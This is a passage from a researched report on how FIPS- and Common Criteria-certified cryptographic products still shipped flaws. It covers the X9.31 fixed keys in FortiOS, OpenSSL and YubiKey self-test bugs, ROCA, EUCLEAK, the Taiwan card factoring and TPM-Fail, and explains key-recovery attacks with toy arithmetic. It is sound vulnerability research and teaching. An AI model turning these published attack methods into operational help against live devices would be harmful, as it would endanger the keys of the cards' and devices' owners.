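Some of these changes could have innocent explanations. The queue saves time when a connection starts. The 32-byte length may come from X9.31, whose seed and key total 32 bytes, and a programmer with a 32-byte buffer might have used all of it for the nonce. Overwriting a shared counter is also an ordinary mistake. The decompiled code shows what changed between releases, but not who asked for each change or why. Juniper's version-control records and internal e-mails might show that.

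## What flaws did other FIPS-validated products contain?

X9.31, the generator that ScreenOS was supposed to run, is safe only while its cipher key stays secret. At least one vendor shipped the same key in different copies of its product, and several others described a fixed key in documents they published to get a certificate.

### How X9.31 works

X9.31 uses a fixed cipher key K, a secret state V that changes after every output, and the current time T. If E means encryption with K, the generator makes each block of random numbers in three steps:

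- I = E(T)
- R = E(I ⊕ V)
- next V = E(R ⊕ I)

R is the output. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying ⊕ again with the same string restores the original.

An attacker who has K can also decrypt, written D. Suppose she sees two consecutive outputs, R₀ and R₁, which the device produced at times T₀ and T₁. Decrypting R₁ and combining the result with E(T₁) gives her the state between the two outputs. Decrypting that state must give R₀ ⊕ E(T₀), so:

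D(D(R₁) ⊕ E(T₁)) = R₀ ⊕ E(T₀)

The only unknowns are the two times, and she knows roughly when the device sent its packets, so she tries nearby times until both sides match. The state after R₁ is then E(R₁ ⊕ E(T₁)), and she can calculate the next output by guessing the next time. Unlike Dual_EC, X9.31 can be run backwards, so she can also recover earlier outputs.

John Kelsey, who later co-wrote SP 800-90 at NIST, described this weakness with three colleagues in 1998. US standards had approved versions of the generator since 1992 and continued to do so until January 2016. NIST's description of the AES version called for a key used only by the generator but gave no instructions for choosing it.

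### Twelve vendors that documented a fixed key

Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, checked how vendors had filled this gap. They used the security policies that vendors must publish. *Attack of the week* (2017), a post on Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, describes the technique as "making a graduate student read every FIPS document on the CMVP website".

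In July 2017 the team found 682 certificates, from 288 vendors, that covered random number generation with X9.31. The policies of 127 vendors did not mention the generator's key, and those of 149 described a method that the researchers considered safe. The other 12 vendors, with 40 product lines, described a fixed key. Cisco, for example, described the key in its Aironet wireless equipment as "statically stored in the code".

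Some of the twelve may not have been vulnerable. BeCrypt told the researchers that the only fixed key in its module was for self-tests. Neopost entered the key for its postal devices at the factory and kept it in tamper-protected memory, which would make an attack difficult if each device had its own key. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its policy but couldn't find the source code to check.

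The count could also be too low, because 127 vendors gave no information and a policy that makes a product appear safe may be wrong. The researchers counted Juniper's SSG 140 as safe based on its policy, but in ScreenOS, Dual_EC supplied the X9.31 key and the X9.31 code never ran.

### Reading FortiOS traffic with a published key

The researchers could obtain the software of only one suspect product, FortiOS 4.3, the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls and VPN gateways. sec-certs lists Level 2 certificate 1810 for two FortiGate models running a November 2011 build of FortiOS 4.0, but the entry doesn't show whether that build belongs to version 4.3.

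In its policy for version 4.3, Fortinet described the key as "generated external to the module". The team found the same key in the software from a FortiGate firewall and in a version for virtual machines. It was a test key from a NIST document for checking X9.31 implementations.

FortiOS made VPN connections easy to attack. With IKEv2, it sent 8 bytes of generator output as a connection identifier and another 16 bytes as a nonce, all unencrypted. It then used the next two blocks of output for the secret number from which both gateways derived their encryption keys.

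The generator's clock counted microseconds. The researchers had to try about two million values for the first timestamp but only 32 for the second, because the second output followed almost at once. Checking all of the roughly 67 million pairs took 12 processor cores under a second. Finding the secret number took another 8,192 guesses and about four seconds. The team then decrypted VPN traffic to its own FortiGate.

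According to Cohney and colleagues, an efficient attack on Dual_EC needs at least 28 consecutive bytes of output and works only for someone who knows d. The attack on FortiOS needed only 24 bytes, and anyone who extracted the key from a copy of the software could carry it out. The researchers think a clock that counted nanoseconds would probably have made the attack too difficult for attackers with modest resources.

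The researchers also scanned the internet and recovered the generator's state from more than 25,000 devices. These devices exposed their administration page to the public, which they don't do by default, so the researchers believe the number of vulnerable devices was much higher. But recovering the state from a web connection doesn't always make it possible to decrypt VPN traffic. Only 152 of the devices also answered VPN requests, and 135 of those sent identical values every time. The researchers recovered the VPN key for 7 of the remaining 17, using only connections they had started themselves.

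Fortinet lists releases 4.3.0 to 4.3.18 as affected. Version 4.3 came out in March 2011, so the flaw had existed for about five and a half years when the researchers reported it in October 2016. Fortinet released a fix the next month. Version 5, released in 2012, no longer used X9.31.

On their website, *The DUHK Attack*, Cohney, Heninger and Green write that nobody can know whether such a flaw is intentional. Asked whether it is a backdoor, they call it "a front door secured by a hotel minibar key". They had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

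### NIST's response

The known-answer test for X9.31 could not reveal a fixed key because the tester supplies the key, K. A product with a fixed key gives the same correct answers as one that makes a new key each time it starts. The standard also didn't require the key to be unpredictable, so a laboratory could find that a vendor who used a fixed key had followed the standard exactly.

Cohney and colleagues argue that the laboratories should still have noticed the twelve policies. This is a fair criticism, since the researchers found them by reading public documents. NIST replied that there were problems with the laboratories' workload, the skill of their staff and their dependence on vendors' fees. It also cited its new five-year limit on certificates, its plan to automate testing, and an effort to make vendors fully responsible for their products' security.

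The five-year limit helps remove old generators. Automated testing seems less relevant to this flaw, because having a computer supply K instead of a human tester reveals no more about the product's own key.

NIST had already advised against X9.31 in 2011 and dropped it in January 2016, apparently without giving a reason. Vendors were slow to switch to the newer generators. Although these were available, 47% of the generator certificates NIST issued from 2008 to 2016 were for X9.31 or another old design. Kelsey told the researchers that soon after joining NIST, he had kept the X9.17 design, on which X9.31 is based, out of SP 800-90. He was surprised to learn in 2016 that products still used it.

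### Self-tests that made random numbers predictable

A vendor can also introduce a flaw by adding the tests that certification requires, as OpenSSL did in version 1.1.1 of its FIPS module (certificate 733). Geoff Lowe of Secure Computing Corporation reported the flaw in 2007.

When a program switched on FIPS mode, the OpenSSL module ran self-tests that gave its random number generator a known key and seed. The module should then have replaced them with unpredictable values, but a coding error in the self-test prevented this. The generator kept the test values, and its only new input was the date and time. Because OpenSSL's code is public, an attacker could look up the test values and guess the time, much as in the attack on FortiOS.

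The error did not affect programs that left FIPS mode off, or the ordinary version of OpenSSL. NIST's algorithm test could not expose it, because the tester provides the key and seed in that test too. The Dual_EC bug that researchers later found in another OpenSSL module also came from code for a required self-test.

Stephen Henson of OpenSSL quickly wrote two patches, but the project couldn't put either into the validated module without approval. On 30 November 2007 NIST (2007) declared the module's generator non-compliant and told users not to use it for any service that needs random bits. Almost every cryptographic program needs them, so the module was, in Steve Marquess's words, "for all practical purposes revoked". Metzger (2007) forwarded his announcement to a cryptography mailing list in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*.

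The repair then became more complicated because the validation programme wanted OpenSSL to fix a harmless bug in the module's continuous test at the same time. FIPS 140-2 draws a boundary around each algorithm as well as around the whole module, and changes inside an algorithm's boundary need more review. OpenSSL could work around the seeding error from outside that boundary, but it could fix the continuous test only from inside. Marquess thought approval might take as little as a couple of weeks but found it hard to estimate. Vendors whose products depended on the module could not replace it until the new version was approved.

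Yubico had a similar problem more than ten years later. It makes YubiKeys, small devices that people plug into a computer to log in or sign documents, and sells a separate FIPS series of them. According to NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018), the module in that series passed FIPS 140 validation at Level 2 on 21 June 2018.

In mid-March 2019, almost nine months later, Yubico discovered that two firmware versions, 4.4.2 and 4.4.4, left predictable data in the buffer that holds random numbers. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) explains that the data came from self-tests the device ran at power-up. Only the device's first operations were weak, because they used up this data and the device then filled the buffer properly.

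The leftover data could fix up to 80 bits of a random value. This mattered little for an RSA key of 2,048 bits or more, but a lot for ECDSA, a common signature method. To sign a document, ECDSA picks a new secret number k and publishes two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r × x) / k (mod n)

Here x is the private key, h is a number calculated from the document, and n is public. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to get x = (s × k − h) / r. In a toy example, n = 23 and a signature has h = 9, r = 3 and s = 19. An attacker who knows k = 4 calculates 19 × 4 − 9 = 67, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. Dividing 21 by 3 gives the private key, 7.

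On the affected YubiKeys, up to 80 of the 256 bits of k were always the same. One signature doesn't reveal the key, but several may contain enough information to calculate it. Four signatures, for example, would give an attacker up to 320 known bits with which to find a 256-bit key.

The attacker still had to collect signatures that the device made immediately after start-up. To log in to a website as the owner, she also had to intercept encrypted connections or control the owner's computer, and she usually needed the password. Yubico saw no evidence that anyone had done this.

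No other YubiKeys had the flaw. The generator in the FIPS series had its own validation number, but the flaw was in the buffer between the generator and the programs that used it. A tester could have found the flaw by collecting the first random numbers after many restarts. NIST's current restart tests would not detect leftover data in a later buffer, because they are run only on the raw noise.

Yubico released repaired firmware on 30 April 2019 and had begun replacing affected devices before it published its advisory that June. NIST revoked the certificate, stating that "the firmware versions have a security flaw". The replacement firmware still had to be certified when the advisory appeared.

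### A password check outside the drive

In December 2009 the German security company SySS reported that it could open several encrypted USB drives without their passwords. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) names SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition and Verbatim's Corporate Secure FIPS Edition among them. The drives encrypted files with 256-bit AES, which SySS did not break.

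The weakness was in how the drives checked passwords. A Windows program on the owner's computer asked for the password and, if it was correct, sent the drive a message to unlock the files. Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010) quotes an account of SySS's finding that this message was the same for every password and every drive of the type. SySS wrote a tool that changed the program in the computer's memory so that it accepted any password, which meant that a long password protected the files no better than a short one.

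Kingston recalled three of its drive ranges, while SanDisk and Verbatim provided software updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all the affected drives had Level 2 certificates, but Route Fifty lists Kingston's drives among those without FIPS certification.

SanDisk stressed that the fault was in the program on the computer, not in the drive's hardware or firmware, according to Dark Reading's *Secure USB Flaw Exposed* (2010). Verbatim took the same position. If the program was outside the cryptographic module's boundary, as these statements suggest, the laboratory could test the drive's encryption without examining the password check.

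But the drive was also flawed, because it did not itself check that anyone had entered the right password before it unlocked. Level 2 requires a module to require a login for each role. If the laboratory treated the fixed message as the login, the drive could pass by rejecting every other message, even though the fixed message did not depend on the owner's password.

Bruneau (2010), in *Secure USB Flaw Exposed*, reports a colleague's claim that the fixed message was the encryption key used inside the drives and that the manufacturer had given every drive the same key. If so, updating only the program on the computer would not have solved the problem.

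### Taking every key from a hardware security module

Banks and phone companies keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, showed how to extract every key from one. Ledger didn't name the product, but CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) reports that the manufacturer, Gemalto, identified it as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2. This card fits inside a server and was also sold in an appliance called the PSE2.

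The PSI-E2 had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 2434* (2015) lists firmware version 5.00.02 and a first validation date of August 2015. Neither Ledger nor CERT-EU states which firmware version the researchers attacked, so it may not have been the one on the certificate.

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) explains the attack. The researchers assumed an intruder already controlled the server but had no password for the card. They took valid commands from the manufacturer's examples, changed bytes at random and sent the results to the card to see whether it mishandled them. This technique, called fuzzing, exposed about 14 memory errors. One of them let the researchers run their own code on the card without logging in.

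They used that code to disable the password check and then installed a program that copied the card's memory, including the key that protected all the others. They also found a way around the signature check on firmware updates, which an intruder could use to install a backdoor that remained even after the owner updated the card. Gemalto has since fixed the vulnerabilities.

FIPS 140 Level 3 requires protection against someone who opens the case, but these researchers attacked the card through its normal commands. The errors were in the module's firmware, so the vendor could not blame a program outside the cryptographic boundary. A laboratory that sent only valid commands would probably have missed these errors.

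NIST's *Certificate #3564* shows that newer firmware for the card passed at Level 3 in November 2019, five months after Gemalto identified the product. The old certificate is now historical, which NIST's *ProtectServer Internal Express 2 (PSI-E2)* attributes to a change in the rules for encrypting keys. That entry doesn't mention the attack, whereas the YubiKey entry names the flaw and links to Yubico's advisory.

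### Where validation left a gap

Validation missed these flaws for different reasons, and each called for a different check:

| Product | Gap in validation | Check that could have exposed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| FortiOS 4.3 | The standard did not require an unpredictable key | Compare the generator's key in two devices |
| OpenSSL module 1.1.1 | A required self-test prevented seeding | Trace the key and seed in normal use |
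| YubiKey FIPS series | A required self-test left data behind | Compare the first random numbers after many restarts |
| SanDisk and Verbatim drives | The password check was apparently outside the boundary | Record the unlock message for two different passwords |
| ProtectServer PSI-E2 | The standard did not require a general search for weaknesses | Send malformed commands |

A stricter rule about keys would have prevented the FortiOS flaw, and with a wider boundary, the test might have covered the drives' password program. More self-tests would not have helped OpenSSL or Yubico, whose errors came from the self-tests they already had. In both cases, customers were safer from the flaw with the ordinary product than with the validated one. Two cases don't show that self-tests do more harm than good, because the faults they catch before a product goes on sale rarely become public.

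## How did smart-card chips evaluated at high levels come to give up their keys?

A smart-card chip is a small computer built to keep its keys secret even from someone who is holding it. Bank cards, passports and login devices such as YubiKeys contain one. Many laptops also have one as a trusted platform module (TPM), which protects the keys for disk encryption and secure start-up. These chips go through the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations, usually at AVA_VAN.4 or 5, so they are a good test of whether a laboratory's search for weaknesses works.

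Two of the most widespread flaws were in software that the German chip maker Infineon supplied with its hardware. ROCA, made public in 2017, let anyone calculate certain private keys from their public keys. EUCLEAK, made public in 2024, let someone copy a chip's signing key with a probe and a few minutes' access to the chip.

### ROCA: primes with a recognisable form

An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers, p and q. The owner publishes the product of the two, N, and relies on nobody being able to find p and q from N in a reasonable time. The usual way to get a prime is to pick random numbers until one passes a primality test, which is slow on a small chip. FIPS 140-2 also required p − 1 and p + 1 each to have a large prime factor. The slow search and this requirement both encourage chip makers to build primes from smaller random pieces instead.

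Infineon's library assembled each prime like this:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Only k and a were random. M was fixed for each range of key lengths, as the product of the first 39 primes for the shortest keys and of the first 225 for the longest. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues worked this out without seeing any of Infineon's code. They generated many keys on Infineon's cards, exported them and noticed that the remainders were unevenly distributed when the primes were divided by small numbers.

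A small example shows the pattern. Let M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders when divided by 210: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Ordinary large primes can leave any of 48 remainders. Suppose the chip picks the primes 227, which is 210 + 17, and 503, which is 2 × 210 + 83, and publishes N = 227 × 503 = 114,181. Dividing N by 210 leaves 151, which is also on the list, because multiplying two powers of 17 gives another power of 17.

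In the toy version, an ordinary N would have a remainder on the list one time in four. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2^154, so a remainder on the list almost certainly means the key came from Infineon's library. The check takes microseconds. In tests, it recognised all 3 million keys from the library and flagged none of a million from OpenSSL.

### From the public key to the private key

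The fixed M took up most of the bits in each prime. In a 512-bit key, p has 256 bits, but M alone has 219. That leaves 37 bits for k, and a adds another 62, so the chip chose among about 2^99 primes instead of 2^256. This is still too many to try one by one.

The mathematician Don Coppersmith had found in the 1990s that anyone who knows half the bits of p can quickly calculate the rest. Knowing the remainder of p after division by a large number works just as well as knowing some of its bits. An attacker can therefore guess a, calculate the remainder from it, and use Coppersmith's method to find k.

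A 2,048-bit key has about 2^255 possible values of a, far too many to try. But M has 971 bits and the method needs only a little over 512, so Nemec and colleagues replaced M with a smaller number that divides it. In the toy version, the attacker can drop the factor 7 and use 30 instead of 210. The powers of 65537 leave only four remainders after division by 30: 1, 17, 19 and 23. She guesses that the remainder is 17, tries 17, 47, 77 and so on in steps of 30, and finds at the eighth attempt that 227 divides N. For the real key, using the smaller number cuts the guesses to about 2^34, each of which takes a fifth of a second.

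| Key length | Guesses, at most | Longest time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^19 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^99 | 2.8 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 2^55 | 1.3 × 10^9 years | Out of reach |

On average the attack takes half as long. The work can be split among computers, so 1,000 cores would break any 2,048-bit key in under two months. Longer keys weren't always safer, because the library changed M only at certain lengths. A 3,072-bit key was far harder to break than a 4,096-bit key because it used the same M as a 2,048-bit key, which left the attacker little to drop from M.

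The researchers broke randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1,024 bits. For 2,048 bits, they instead generated 137,000 keys, used the private halves to pick the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and broke each of those within a week. The cost in the table is an extrapolation, but a well-founded one, because the attack is a long series of nearly identical steps.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to file tax forms, run companies and vote online. The state kept a public directory of the cards' public keys, so an attacker could get one without stealing a card. Nemec and colleagues sampled the directory and found the pattern in 71,417 of 130,152 citizens' keys, about 55%, and in all 4,414 keys of "e-residents", foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. None of the 30,471 keys for the mobile-phone version had it. All the affected keys were 2,048 bits long. The sample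 implied that there were at least hundreds of thousands of breakable keys in the whole population.

Breaking a key would have cost about $20,000 on average, so an attacker could have afforded to impersonate one business owner, but impersonating 1,000 voters would have cost about $20 million. An attacker who owned the computers and paid only for electricity would have spent under $1,000 per key. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates for them, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials reported no sign of identity theft. Estonia had published the source code of its voting servers in 2013, but that did not protect against a flaw in the voters' cards.

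The library was used well beyond Estonia. The researchers found the pattern in Slovak identity cards, in the TPMs of 10 of 41 laptops and in 447 keys that software developers used on GitHub, and they estimated that tens of millions of devices or more were affected. Infineon stored the library in read-only memory on many chips, so owners couldn't repair them. Owners could only generate a key elsewhere and load it onto the chip, choose a less affected key length, or replace the device.

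### What the evaluators of the RSA library could have seen

Nemec and colleagues found the library in devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates, the latter at EAL5 with additions. EMVCo, the body that sets standards for payment cards, had also approved it. Nemec and colleagues identified the library as probably version 1.02.013 and later. Starting in 2012, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified several Infineon chips with an elliptic-curve library of the same version number, so those certificates probably covered the RSA library too.

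Key generation was inside the evaluated boundary. Infineon stated in 2017 that BSI had certified the key-generation function as part of the library and that nobody had known of a mathematical weakness in it. This is believable, but it means the evaluation had confirmed little about how unpredictable the primes were, since a laboratory could check that the chip followed its design without checking whether the design was sound.

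A conformance test would have found nothing wrong, because the numbers were prime, encryption and decryption worked, and the chip's random number generator worked properly. The flaw was in how the library used the random numbers to generate primes. Infineon's method resembled one that the cryptographers Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier had published for smart cards. The published method chooses a new random base each time and doesn't have this weakness, but Infineon always used 65537.

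This flaw was visible in the library's output, unlike the problem with the Dual_EC constants. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and dividing any power of 65537 by 11 leaves 1 or 10. Every N from the library therefore also leaves 1 or 10, which an ordinary N does only one time in five. Neither scheme required testers to check for this, but a tester who generated 20 keys on the chip and divided each N by 11 would have had overwhelming evidence that the primes weren't random.

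### EUCLEAK: timing the division by a secret number

The second Infineon flaw concerned ECDSA, the signature method also involved in the flaw in Yubico's FIPS series. It again put the private key at risk through k, the secret number used to compute each signature. The chip has to divide by k, which in this arithmetic means finding its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k.

Infineon's library found the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of ordinary divisions. For k = 4 and n = 23, as in the toy signature described for the YubiKey, the chain is:

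- 23 = 5 × 4 + 3
- 4 = 1 × 3 + 1
- 3 = 3 × 1 + 0

The quotients are 5, 1 and 3. Someone who learns them can work backwards from 1 to find k. The first step gives 3 × 1 = 3, the second gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which is k, and the third gives 5 × 4 + 3 = 23. For k = 2 the chain has only two steps. The number of steps and the time each one takes depend on the secret, so a chip that doesn't hide these differences leaks k to anyone who can time it closely.

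Infineon had anticipated this kind of attack. The chip multiplied k by a random "mask" before inverting it, so an eavesdropper recovered only the masked number. But *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the mask was short enough for an attacker to try every value.

Thomas Roche works at NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure chips. He had no access to Infineon's code, and a YubiKey doesn't reveal its private keys, so he first bought a cheap programmable card, the Feitian A22, with a similar Infineon chip. He could load keys he had chosen onto this card and compare the chip's radiation with the numbers it was processing. He could also run signature checking, which Infineon had protected less because it involves no secret. Signature checking uses the same inversion, and he learned from it how the algorithm worked.

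He noticed early in 2022 that the time the inversion took varied. He took until March 2024 to turn this into an attack, pausing for long periods and once deciding to give up. In April 2024 he repeated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to open the device and hold an electromagnetic probe just above the chip while it signs, for a total of a few minutes. Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer, and fits in a backpack. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. Calculating the key afterwards took about 24 hours, which he thinks better software could reduce to under an hour.

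If the owner logs in with a password as well as the YubiKey, the attacker also needs the password. She must repeat the measurement for every website whose key she wants, then return the device before the owner misses it. Roche could cut open the plastic case of a similar model in minutes without breaking the device, but he didn't study how to close it again so that the owner wouldn't notice. He advises owners to keep using affected YubiKeys because they protect against fake login pages, which are a much more common danger than this attack.

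This was a narrower threat than ROCA, which needed no access to the card. But a secure chip is supposed to protect its keys from exactly this kind of attacker, who has the device and laboratory tools.

### About 80 evaluations

Roche traced the library's history through public certification documents. He counted 77 Common Criteria evaluations of Infineon chips with the library between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for the TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. There were also 27 "maintenances", in which a certification body extends a certificate to a slightly changed product. None of them led to a fix for the inversion.

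The count assumes that every version of the library had the flaw. Roche demonstrated the full attack on two products, found strong signs of the same leak in a third, the Optiga Trust M, and saw a matching pattern in an Infineon TPM without proving that it could be exploited. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips were affected. The two chip models he attacked account for about ten of the evaluations. Many of the 77 evaluations covered a new version of a chip that a laboratory already knew, so they weren't all independent. Still, missing the leak in about ten evaluations at the highest grade is a poor result, since an outsider first noticed it by looking at how long an operation took.

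The signature function was inside the boundary, and resistance to this kind of measurement is a central part of testing at AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators also had an advantage over Roche because, he says, they see the source code. But they had much less time and had to divide it among all the chip's functions. According to Roche, no one had previously published a side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm, and some researchers considered it safe. An evaluator who saw a known countermeasure protecting an algorithm with no known attack may have moved on.

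### How one library reached so many certificates

Many other certified products, such as the Feitian A22, also used the library. Infineon's chip and library were certified at EAL6 with additions, and Feitian's card, or one very like it, was certified at EAL5 with additions in 2018. Passport software from several companies, including MaskTech and Eviden, also calls Infineon's library when it runs on an Infineon chip. Under composite evaluation, the laboratories that evaluated these products could rely on the chip's certificate for the library.

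Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled code, whereas Roche writes that laboratories have the source code. Both could be right if the chip's own laboratory sees the source code and the laboratories that test cards built on the chip receive only compiled code. In that case, only the chip's laboratory could have found either Infineon flaw by reading the source code, however many products were later built on the chip.

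Some products on Infineon chips did not inherit the flaws, because large card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own cryptographic libraries. Nemec and colleagues examined 13 payment cards, six of them with Infineon chips, and did not find the ROCA pattern in any. Smaller companies have good reasons to use the supplied library, which is ready-made and includes protection against side channels. The flaws were therefore concentrated among the companies least able to check the code.

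### Repairs and certificates

Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about ROCA in February 2017, eight months before they made it public, and Infineon confirmed the flaw and warned its customers. BSI went on certifying the affected chip family, and in 2020 it renewed the certificate for the M7892 B11, the model in Feitian's card, at EAL6 with additions. That certificate still covered version 1.02.013 of Infineon's elliptic-curve library. Even after ROCA, the evaluators had not found the serious flaw in that library that Roche would exploit four years later.

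In April 2024 Roche informed Infineon, Yubico, Feitian, BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI, and later met both agencies to discuss the details. When he published in September, the chip family in the YubiKey still held active certificates at AVA_VAN.5. Yubico accepted within a week that the whole YubiKey 5 series was affected. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and did so in firmware 5.7 on 6 May 2024. Owners can't update the firmware of older YubiKeys.

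Infineon repaired its library by making the mask as long as the numbers it protects. The company offered Roche a repaired TPM to examine, but he declined because he couldn't verify the change without the source code, and left the job to the Common Criteria laboratories. NinjaLab wrote on its web page about the attack that, as far as it knew, the repaired library had not yet passed an evaluation. At that point, a buyer who required a certificate could get only the flawed version.

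### Taiwan's citizen cards

An earlier case had a cruder cause. Taiwan's citizens can use a smart card to file taxes and deal with government offices online. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) downloaded the cards' public keys and calculated the matching private keys for 184 of the more than two million that were 1,024 bits long.

The researchers first looked for keys that shared a prime. If one card's public key contains the number 143 and another's contains 187, computing their greatest common divisor gives the shared prime, 11, without factoring either number. Dividing by 11 then gives the other primes, 13 and 17. Checking all the real keys against one another took 45 minutes on a desktop processor and broke 103 of them. One prime appeared in 46 keys. It was the first prime above 2^511 + 2^510. A chip would produce this prime if its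 random number generator delivered only zeros, the software set the top two bits to 1, and the chip then searched upwards for a prime.

Other primes consisted of a short pattern such as 001, repeated, with the halves of each 32-bit word swapped. The researchers generated every prime of this type and tested which keys it divided. Then they used Coppersmith's method to find primes that differed from a pattern in some bits, which brought the total to 184 factored keys.

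BSI had certified the cards' Renesas chip under Common Criteria at EAL4 with additions, after tests by the laboratory T-Systems, and the finished card from Chunghwa Telecom had passed FIPS 140-2 at Level 2. SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the researchers' website on the case, explains why neither certification prevented the failure. The chip's random number generator sometimes got stuck. The Common Criteria report left further processing of the generator's output to the card's software developer, but the certificate didn't depend on whether the developer did it. The card's software processed the output and checked for failures only in FIPS mode. The FIPS certificate covered only that mode but didn't prevent the card from having another.

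Taiwan's certificate authority estimated that it had issued about 10,000 cards in the wrong mode, and blamed human error. Strictly speaking, the FIPS certificate did not cover those cards. Citizens had no way of knowing this, and the authority's website described its cards as accredited. SmartFacts points out that FIPS mode might not have been enough either. If the pattern 001 is repeated and split into 16-bit blocks, the first block is 0010010010010010 and the second is 0100100100100100. Neighbouring blocks differ, so the output passes the continuous test.

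When the researchers reported the first 103 keys in April 2012, the authority replaced only the cards that held them. Other cards with faulty generators therefore stayed in use, including some whose keys the researchers broke later. After seeing the longer list in June 2013, the authority began tracing the whole batch through 408 registration offices.

### TPM-Fail and Minerva

In 2019, two more groups found ECDSA leaks in certified hardware without touching the chip, by measuring only how long it took to return a signature. If signing is slightly faster when k is small, an attacker can pick out the fastest signatures, infer that the leading bits of k in each are zero, and combine this information to calculate the private key.

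In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues reported such a leak in Intel's TPM, which is firmware in the computer's main chips, and in a separate STMicroelectronics TPM chip with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 with additions. They recovered a key from Intel's TPM after about 1,300 signatures and from the STMicroelectronics chip after fewer than 40,000. They also attacked a VPN server across a network by timing 45,000 connections. Signing is one of a TPM's basic functions, so buyers would expect an evaluation to cover it. Intel released a firmware update in November 2019.

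The Minerva attack, which Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues described in *Minerva* (2020), worked against five software libraries and an Atmel smart-card chip with a FIPS 140-2 certificate. It needed about 2,100 signatures from the card. The signature function was inside the cryptographic module, but under FIPS 140-2 a laboratory had to examine side channels only if the vendor claimed to protect against them. The same researchers also applied their improved method to the TPM-Fail measurements and reduced the number of signatures needed from about 40,000 to 900.

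## How common are flaws in certified products, and do higher levels help?

Famous failures don't show how often certified products have flaws, because researchers seldom publish papers about products they fail to break. Measuring the rate requires matching a list of certified products against a list of known flaws. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic did this for Common Criteria and linked about 7% of certificates to a known vulnerability, though that figure depends heavily on how they matched the two lists.

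### Matching certificates to vulnerabilities

NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists publicly reported vulnerabilities and gives the vendor, name and version of each affected product in a standard format. Common Criteria certificates don't use that format, so someone has to compare the names to match certified products with their vulnerabilities.

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) wrote a program to match 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates to database entries. It looks for entries with the same vendor, a matching version number and a similar product name. It measures similarity by the number of characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one name into the other. A certificate for version 5.1.2 can match an entry for version 5.1, since a flaw in 5.1 probably affects 5.1.2 too.

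Two of the researchers manually checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates. They judged 89% of the matches correct and found no wrong matches for 81 of the certificates.

A larger problem is that the program found a database entry for only 684 certificates, or 13%. For the rest, the absence of a known vulnerability means little. The product may have no flaws, nobody may have looked for any, or the program may have failed to match its name.

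The researchers call their count a lower bound, which is probably right, but some errors push the count up. About one match in nine is wrong, and the program counts a flaw anywhere in a product, even in a part that the laboratory didn't evaluate. For example, Norway's scheme certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers couldn't connect to its local network. The program would count a flaw in the camera's network interface, although the laboratory probably never tested that interface.

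### How many products, and when the flaws surfaced

The program linked 88 active certificates (5%) and 274 archived ones (7%) to at least one vulnerability. These 362 are 7% of all certificates but 53% of those with a database entry. The true share could be far from either figure. The 7% counts every product without an entry as free of vulnerabilities, while the 53% excludes those products, which are more likely to be obscure.

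Kaluvuri and colleagues had earlier matched a smaller group of products by hand, all operating systems and databases at EAL4 with additions. Among products under a maintenance agreement, 22% of the operating systems and 25% of the databases had known vulnerabilities, compared with 85% of the databases without one. The groups were probably small, since a chart of such databases in the study shows only 13. The researchers also didn't claim that the flaws affected the certified configurations. Still, their results suggest that known flaws are common in widely used software, whether or not it has a certificate.

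In the Masaryk data, 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public on the day of certification. Evaluators are supposed to search public sources for known weaknesses, so they may have missed some of these. Or the vendor may have patched the certified version without changing its number, or the flaw may have been outside the evaluated part. The public documents often don't show which explanation is right. Another 40% or so became public while the certificate was valid, and about a fifth after it ended.

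Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates that vendors had issued after a vulnerability became public. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public before the product was first certified. Another changed the user guidance so that a vulnerable feature would stay switched off. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

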